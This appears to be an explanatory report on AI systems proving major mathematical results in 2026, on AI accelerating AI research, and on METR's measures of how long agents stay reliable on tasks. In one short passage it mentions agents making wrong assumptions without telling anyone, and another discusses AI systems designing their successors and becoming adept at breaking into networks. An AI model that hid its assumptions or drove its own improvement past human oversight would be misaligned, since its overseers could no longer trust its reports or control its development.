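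*A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Fourteen million tokens is around ten million words, far more than a person could write in a year. But a single copy of the model writing 100 tokens a second would produce them in about 39 hours. Even at $100 per million tokens, they would cost $1,400, though failed runs may have added to the total.

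OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Two companies' models reached the result independently, which suggests that the newest models had become capable of it and makes a lucky hit in one unusually long search a less likely explanation.

Both companies checked their proofs in Lean. Claude models wrote Anthropic's formal proof, and other copies of Claude compared it with the printed version. OpenAI's formal proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, but it is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. According to Novaknown, both companies relied on an informal step to connect the Lean code to the papers, because the code measured time on a theoretical machine and the papers used a model closer to an ordinary computer. In early November, an independent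 researcher, Carlos Toledo, reported machine checks that connected the two.

People also soon began to absorb the ideas. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists simpler proofs that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted within days. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

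The next result concerns the limits of quantum computers. Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, and we count how many times it looks at the string. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, but a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions at once. If the string has a hidden repeating pattern, a quantum computer may need exponentially fewer looks, and the quantum method for factoring large numbers depends on this. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could also need exponentially fewer looks on random strings, which almost never have a pattern.

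They reduced the question to one about polynomials. After *T* looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, with degree at most 2*T* and values between 0 and 1. To imitate the quantum computer, an ordinary computer has to estimate this polynomial while reading only a few bits. That is easy if some bits matter much more than others. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

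$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

The influence of a bit is the change in *f* when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Bit 4 has an influence of 0.25, bits 1 and 2 have 0.02 each, and bit 3 has 0.01. Bit 4 alone determines whether *f* lies between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9.

The theorem is that every polynomial of this kind has at least one bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the polynomial's variance and *d* its degree. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of bits. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, simplify the polynomial, and repeat until little uncertainty remains. The number of looks it needs grows only as a power of *T*, so a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random strings with exponentially fewer looks.

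The startup Physical Superintelligence, or PSI, found the proof with its own research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system completed the proof on the third day of the run. PSI then had the system work on related problems, and in doing so it improved the original result twice. Lean accepted the final version. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the full proof and wrote an explanation for other experts. They describe the proof as drawing on and extending several existing lines of work.

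In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not know how much PSI's system contributed beyond the model itself. He was surprised that OpenAI's October results did not include the conjecture, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If so, a run of several days solved a problem that a quick attempt had not. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two attempts used different companies' models as well as different set-ups. Aaronson also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves, given some more years.

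### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places all these points on one vertical line in the complex plane. This implies that the count of primes stays close to a simple estimate. For example, there are about 2.2 quintillion primes below 10<sup>20</sup>, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 20 billion.

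Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. The work took about six weeks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's publication of a result on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

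Alpöge's own account is the main evidence for who did what. He chose the direction. A proof of a related theorem, for curves over finite number systems, uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same points, a repetition with no obvious counterpart in whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. He credits Claude with the decisive step, which Maier describes as a chain of operations called theta lifts that imitates the missing repetition. The chain's length must grow in proportion to the square root of the length of the sum over primes. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

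So the person supplied the strategy for the proof, and the model supplied a central idea and most of the technical work. Nobody has shown that Claude could have done it alone. In August an Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it failed. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), that attempt did improve a result on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. The published accounts do not separate the effects of better models, expert guidance and extra time on the success in November.

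The checking was unusually thorough. Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in total, without a paper. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had reviewed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this statement. Several proof-checking kernels in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that are mathematically proven to reject any false proof. The communities certified the result within a day.

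On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed. Rubinstein is writing a human-readable account with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further statements, which it did not prove outright.

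### What run time contributed

Long runs alone don't produce proofs like these. *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026) describes a hobby project in which an agent worked through more than 200 research cycles over six months and, by May 2026, had made no progress towards a proof. Six months is far longer than the three days PSI's system needed or the six weeks Alpöge and Claude spent, although the problems and the amounts of computation differed.

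A stronger model can still need a long run to find a proof. Claude used 14 million tokens on 3-SAT, more than would fit in a chat answer, and someone who stopped PSI's run after one day would have concluded that the system had failed. These results required both a system capable of finding the proof and enough run time to find it.

### The argument from perfect checking

Critics can accept all of this and still deny that it brings superintelligence closer. Mathematical proofs can be checked almost perfectly, which helps both in training models and in sorting good proofs from bad ones afterwards. Most important work can't be checked this way. No program can certify that a company's strategy is wise or that a treaty will hold for twenty years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance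 on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's finding that the best models fell short on Epoch's own office work fits this view.

But a checker cannot find a proof. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step offers ten plausible choices, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, too many for any computer to test. The model has to propose good candidates, which requires something like mathematical judgement. More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts came without Lean code, so no formal checker had confirmed those arguments. The three withdrawals show that some errors got through. Mathematicians had understood almost none of the proofs when OpenAI released them, so the small number of withdrawals on the first day is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

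Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that success in checkable work is alarming enough on its own. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better. That would matter a great deal if testable improvements to AI also improved its judgement in other fields, but the proofs do not show that they would.

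The limit also does little to weaken the claim that persistence alone can make these systems dangerous, because some harmful work is easy to check. An agent can find out in seconds whether a stolen password opens an account. A system that excelled only where it could test its results might still be very good at breaking into computer networks, even if it were poor at diplomacy.

### Solving problems and understanding them

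In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a stand-in for the real aim of understanding it. Mathematicians value a good proof partly for methods they can use elsewhere, so a result that nobody can explain adds little at first beyond the fact that it is true.

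The Riemann proof is an extreme example. Alpöge and Claude drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge chose not to publish. But a badly explained proof can still contain good ideas, and people and models have started extracting them. The 3-SAT result became simpler within days, experts could read the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, and the Riemann code shrank by a factor of more than 200 in under a week. Aaronson expects that mathematicians may need years to understand the new solutions.

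The medallists' complaint is mainly about what is good for mathematics, so it does not establish a limit on AI's abilities. A system can be far better than people at finding proofs and worse at explaining them. Such a system would not be superintelligent, in the sense of surpassing people at almost every kind of cognitive work, but it would still surpass mathematicians at one of the things they do best.

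### Creative leaps and the 1911 test

The AI researcher Tom Zahavy makes a deeper objection in a paper arguing that language models cannot make creative leaps. On this view, a model may be excellent at working out what follows from existing ideas but unable to produce the new ideas on which a science is built. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof could be an example, since it extends and combines existing methods.

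Other results fit the objection less well. The training text overwhelmingly treated the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a safe assumption, and the models found that it was false. The same happened with matrix multiplication. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*<sup>ω</sup>, and Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2, but in November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Moshkovitz's reaction to the Unique Games proof also suggests that the model did more than follow familiar patterns. A defender of Zahavy could reply that all these proofs answer questions people had posed, within a framework people had built, whereas Einstein's theory of gravity changed the framework.

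Demis Hassabis has proposed testing for this kind of leap by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If no later text slipped into the training data, the system could not have memorised the answer. Much of the knowledge it would need already existed. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted.

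If a model passed this test, the result would be very hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot make conceptual leaps. A failure would be more ambiguous, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a tiny fraction of what today's models train on, and the model might fail simply because it had too little data. Even this leap could be partly checked, since general relativity predicts the extra drift of Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, and a system could test a candidate theory against that known figure. Recognizing that a new theory of gravity was worth looking for would be harder, and examiners would give away part of that step if they named the problem.

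### The predictions that failed

The proofs contradicted several specific expectations. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved around 2035, and as recently as July they had predicted the 2040s. Mowshowitz adds that many of them had probably not updated their numbers for some time. In August, just over three months before the proof, Claude improved the bound on the zeros, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

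The results also rule out the strong claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. They weaken LeCun's argument that errors must ruin any long series of steps. According to Maier, Alpöge's archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The system could repair its mistakes because a proof assistant exposed them.

Language models could still level off somewhere above their present ability, or improve much more slowly in fields without a checker. The unreleased models may also differ from the transformers that critics had in mind. But anyone who expects AI to plateau before it can do original research now has to make an exception for mathematics.

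## Language models doing AI research

In AI research, as in mathematics, a researcher can often test an idea automatically. An AI researcher changes the training code, trains a small model and sees whether its score rises. If language models could take over this work, they might find a better design than the transformer. Even if the plateau claim is true, superintelligence could then arrive in a different kind of system that language models had invented.

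Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems designing better AI systems, which then design better ones still. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the most famous early version of the idea came from I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

### How the loop speeds up or fades

One round of the loop has four steps:

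1. Developers use a model for part of their research, such as writing code for experiments.
2. With its help they find improvements sooner, such as better training methods, data or network designs.
3. They train a new model that includes the improvements.
4. The new model does more of the research, or does it faster, and the next round begins.

Each new model speeds up research, but the easiest improvements come first, so each round takes more work than the one before. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and every new model doubles the speed of research. The table gives the length of each round in months.

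| Work needed, compared with the round before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three times as much | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

In the top row, the rounds add up to less than 48 months, no matter how many there are. This is the arithmetic behind the phrase "intelligence explosion". No laboratory could keep shortening the rounds indefinitely, because even perfect researchers have to wait for a model to train. In the bottom row, the models keep improving, but more and more slowly.

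The table assumes that all of the research speeds up together. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days and AI cuts 90 days of the work to almost nothing. The other ten days of work take as long as before, so the project runs at most ten times faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI did the 90% ten times faster instead of instantly, the project would run only 5.3 times faster. Automating 95% of the work raises the maximum speedup to 20 times, and automating 99% raises it to 100 times, so the speedup depends heavily on the last few per cent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own research, reports that the company has already run into it. As Claude wrote more of the code, the people who reviewed it became a bottleneck.

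### Anthropic's figures on its own work

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

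Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to speed it up while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so real training runs did not become 52 times faster. But the models were given the same task, and the improvement between them is large.

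Claude agents have also run a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers, while the agents closed 97%. The agents used 800 hours of combined running time, perhaps ten times what the two people spent, and cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

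Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how poorly people answer such surveys.

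### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which let it include unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

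| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast have scores risen since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much does the answer depend on the method of analysis? | It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| What is the figure with models from all developers included? | 1.4 |
| How much of the current acceleration comes from AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

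On a simple reading, the last figure means that without AI's contribution, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part at the start, in late 2025.

New training methods are a rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of progress had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models. But the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, well within METR's comparison period. Their arrival cannot by itself explain a second acceleration a year later, though refinements to the method might explain some of it.

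Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts access to and free use of their models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the part of the finding that matters most to the loop.

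One dispute suggests that Anthropic was not simply exaggerating how much AI speeds up its research. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up this work "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in the private report. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

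METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomised trial, gives more direct evidence about individual researchers. Participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an existing model further. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures only the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, on a task with a clear score.

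### Researchers' time and computing power

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose each source supplied half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

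$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 2$$

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics in which the two count equally:

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If experiment compute stays on its usual trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of roughly four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She stresses that this number is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure, but they could be making the same kinds of mistake as in the earlier surveys.

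In this formula, extra labour always helps, though less and less. A hundredfold increase would make discovery ten times faster. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that extra labour helps less than this in real research. A team can write code and prepare tests in hours instead of days, but it still needs chips, electricity and clean data to find out whether an idea works, so working faster mostly lengthens the queue for chips.

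If O'Shei is right, research has a ceiling like the one in the 100-day project, and the speed-up will stop when experiments take up nearly all the time. METR's doubling is consistent with both views, because both allow a large gain before the ceiling. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence against a ceiling close to the present rate, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The supply of chips is also growing, so any ceiling would rise over time.

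### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Better judgement could ease the shortage of chips. A researcher who gets the same result from half as many experiments has in effect doubled the laboratory's computing power for research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill, which they call experimental research taste, on eight new, open-ended AI research tasks.

The model under test planned each experiment and interpreted the results. The same coding agent always carried out the work, so differences in programming ability did not affect the comparison. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, or 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and measured the models against the best human attempt at each task.

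Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human run. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's true advantage could be slight. Under Cotra's formula, a 2.3-fold increase in effective experiment compute would make discovery about 1.5 times faster.

Since December 2025 the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Yet their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. This can happen if scores level off late in a run. Suppose an expert's score rises only from 80 to 82 in the second half. A model that stays two points ahead reaches 82 at the halfway mark, so it counts as twice as efficient because it matched the expert's final score in half the time. The three-month doubling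 may therefore overstate the models' progress.

TasteVal also gives the model its research problem. Choosing a problem worth solving is a different skill, and models do worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people. The test has only 92 pairs, so random guessing would do at least as well as Fable 5 about once in 25 attempts. It also measures only agreement with experts, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have produced better research.

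In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Anthropic has tested models on smaller decisions within a project. It asked them for the next step at 129 points where its researchers had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at rescuing a project that has gone wrong, but this is weak evidence that they could lead one.

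### Finding a replacement for the transformer

If the transformer has a limit, the indirect route to superintelligence requires more than faster research. A model must propose a design without that limit, and a company must train it at full scale. Anthropic states that all current frontier models use the transformer, so in June 2026 none used a replacement designed by either a person or a model. A model may have suggested a smaller change that a company then adopted, but outsiders might not know because companies keep many details of their designs secret.

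METR's findings also suggest that AI has probably not yet designed a major change at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But researchers at the company described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions could come soon.

Anthropic argues that great new ideas matter less than people think. Inventions like the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. This is a reasonable argument that AI will speed up progress within the present approach. It is much less convincing as an argument that AI will overcome a limit of the transformer, because researchers would then need one of the rare inventions. In one of Anthropic's three scenarios for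 the future, progress stalls until someone finds a new architecture. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the trends it measures has flattened.

Models might still find a new architecture through persistent search. An agent could propose thousands of designs, train a small version of each and keep the best. This test is automatic, like checking a mathematical proof, but less reliable. The best design at 100 million parameters may be worse than others at a trillion, and testing it at that size could occupy a large share of a company's chips for months. A thousand agents working nonstop would produce candidates quickly, but they would all have to wait for the same few large training runs.

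### Whether an explosion is under way

In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam titled an essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* This was a fair question given the public record at the time. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could see an unchanged rate of progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. Even people close to the subject expected only a small speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

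METR's report partly answers the question, because the acceleration is easier to see once unreleased models are included. But the rate of progress could double once without leading to an explosion, since companies might have gained a great deal from coding agents and have much less to gain from the next improvement. The top row of the table above would require the rate to keep rising. If Anthropic were still progressing at twice the old rate in late 2027, AI's help would probably have grown over the year, as Cotra's argument about harder ideas implies, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty. Four times the old rate would be much stronger evidence that the loop was accelerating.

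Several forecasters drew conclusions before there was a second measurement. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. According to *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now has an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline. Mowshowitz takes the possibility seriously but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much, and he advises readers to also prepare for a mostly normal 2029. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had given a slower forecast, with a chance of more than 60% that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

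### Newport's objection

Newport says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that many key innovations are missing. He thinks the idea of recursive self-improvement lets AI companies avoid the technical question by claiming that their models will work it out. He calls it "a rhetorical crutch" for discussing science fiction without the relevant details.

Other critics suspect a commercial motive. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big companies were joining a "hype train". It also notes that Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company planning to sell shares benefits from sounding close to a breakthrough, which is a good reason to want outside evidence. METR supplied such evidence five months later.

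Newport's charge was stronger when he made it, before METR's report appeared. The companies' case now includes a measured acceleration, an outside estimate of how much AI contributed to it, and a controlled comparison with human experts. But METR's figures cover well-specified tasks. They measure how fast models are improving and don't show that this improvement leads to superintelligence, which may require something that faster improvement does not supply.

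The companies could reply that nobody can describe an invention before someone makes it. In August 2026 nobody could have explained how Claude and Alpöge would prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. But mathematicians had stated that problem exactly, and a proof assistant could check a proof. AI researchers can tell when a model scores higher on their tests, but they have no comparable way to check whether a new design removes the limit Newport has in mind.

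## What longer runs and repeated attempts add

An operator can get more out of an agent by letting it work longer or try again, without improving the model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a January 2026 post, summarised in *LLM Coding Notes*, that stamina limits how much intellectual work people get done and that language models had greatly relaxed this limit. Agents "never get tired, they never get demoralized", he wrote, and they keep trying where a person would have stopped for the day. Watching an agent struggle with a problem for 30 minutes and then solve it made him "feel the AGI".

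In October 2025, Karpathy said that agents could not yet do an employee's job and that fixing their weaknesses would take about a decade. But in February 2026, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as quoted on Simon Willison's blog.

His January post also lists agents' faults. They make wrong assumptions without telling anyone, fail to notice when they are confused, and write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do. An agent that misunderstands its task at the start will work just as tirelessly on the wrong task.

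Extending a single run therefore gives a model more chances to make a fatal mistake, while using the extra time for separate attempts gives it more chances to succeed.

### Measuring the length of a task

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to try most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to the results, which has this form when difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time:

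$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

*P*(*t*) is the agent's predicted chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. *T*<sub>50</sub>, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

A time horizon of ten hours refers to tasks that take a person ten hours, not to how long the agent can work. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than a person, but they may also run for days on something they never finish.

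METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 agents could each solve one. An agent with a short time horizon can therefore do an enormous amount of work if the work splits into independent pieces. Some kinds of harm may split up in the same way, so a short time horizon is only partly reassuring about whether persistence alone can make models dangerous.

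### The latest figures and their uncertainty

The longest measured horizon rose faster in 2026 than people close to the measurements expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that it was about five hours in January, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

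The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to give a narrower range. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means a 50% horizon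 of 40 hours, the result is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend a week on a timed test problem.

Even with careful timing, horizon estimates can be far off. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An estimate of 40 hours could then mean a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours. Counting the people who failed at a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of statistical model also affects the estimates. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

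The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. It changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, because an error that affects every model equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

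### The half-life model

A 50% success rate is too low for most practical purposes, so it helps to know how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below 80% or 99%. Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every hour of the task.

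If that hourly rate is *h*, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is:

$$P(t) = e^{-ht}$$

Setting this to one half gives *T*<sub>50</sub> = ln 2 / *h*, so the formula can also be written as:

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

This is the law of radioactive decay. An agent with a horizon of ten hours has a 25% chance at a 20-hour task and about a 6% chance at a 40-hour task. It is also the formula for errors multiplying over steps, with hours in place of steps. To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability *r*, solve for *t*:

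$$t_r = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln r}{\ln 0.5}$$

An agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 3.2 hours, 90% on tasks of up to an hour and a half, and 99% on tasks of up to about nine minutes. Nobody has directly measured a 99% horizon for such an agent. METR explains that this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a faulty set-up, no agent could reach 99% at any task length.

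### How well the half-life model fits

Ord's half-life model was roughly right for the data he had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The fit is worse on METR's later set of tasks, where OpenAI's o1-preview had a 50% horizon of 19 minutes and an 80% horizon of about three minutes, compared with the six that Ord's model predicts.

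Gus Hamilton refitted the same kind of data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

If *κ* is 1, this is Ord's model. If *κ* is below 1, the hourly risk of failure falls the longer an agent goes without failing. Hamilton estimated a *κ* of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a ten-hour horizon, using 0.7 for *κ*.

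| Length of task for a person | Success with constant risk (Ord) | Success with falling risk (Weibull, *κ* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 99% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 87% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% | 73% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 3% |

Compared with the first curve, Hamilton's predicts that agents will be less reliable on short tasks but more likely to complete very long ones. The lower reliability on short tasks is a problem for someone who wants an assistant to book flights correctly. But an operator who can tolerate 30 failures for each success would get a 100-hour task done if Hamilton's curve is right, and would need about 1,000 attempts if the first curve is.

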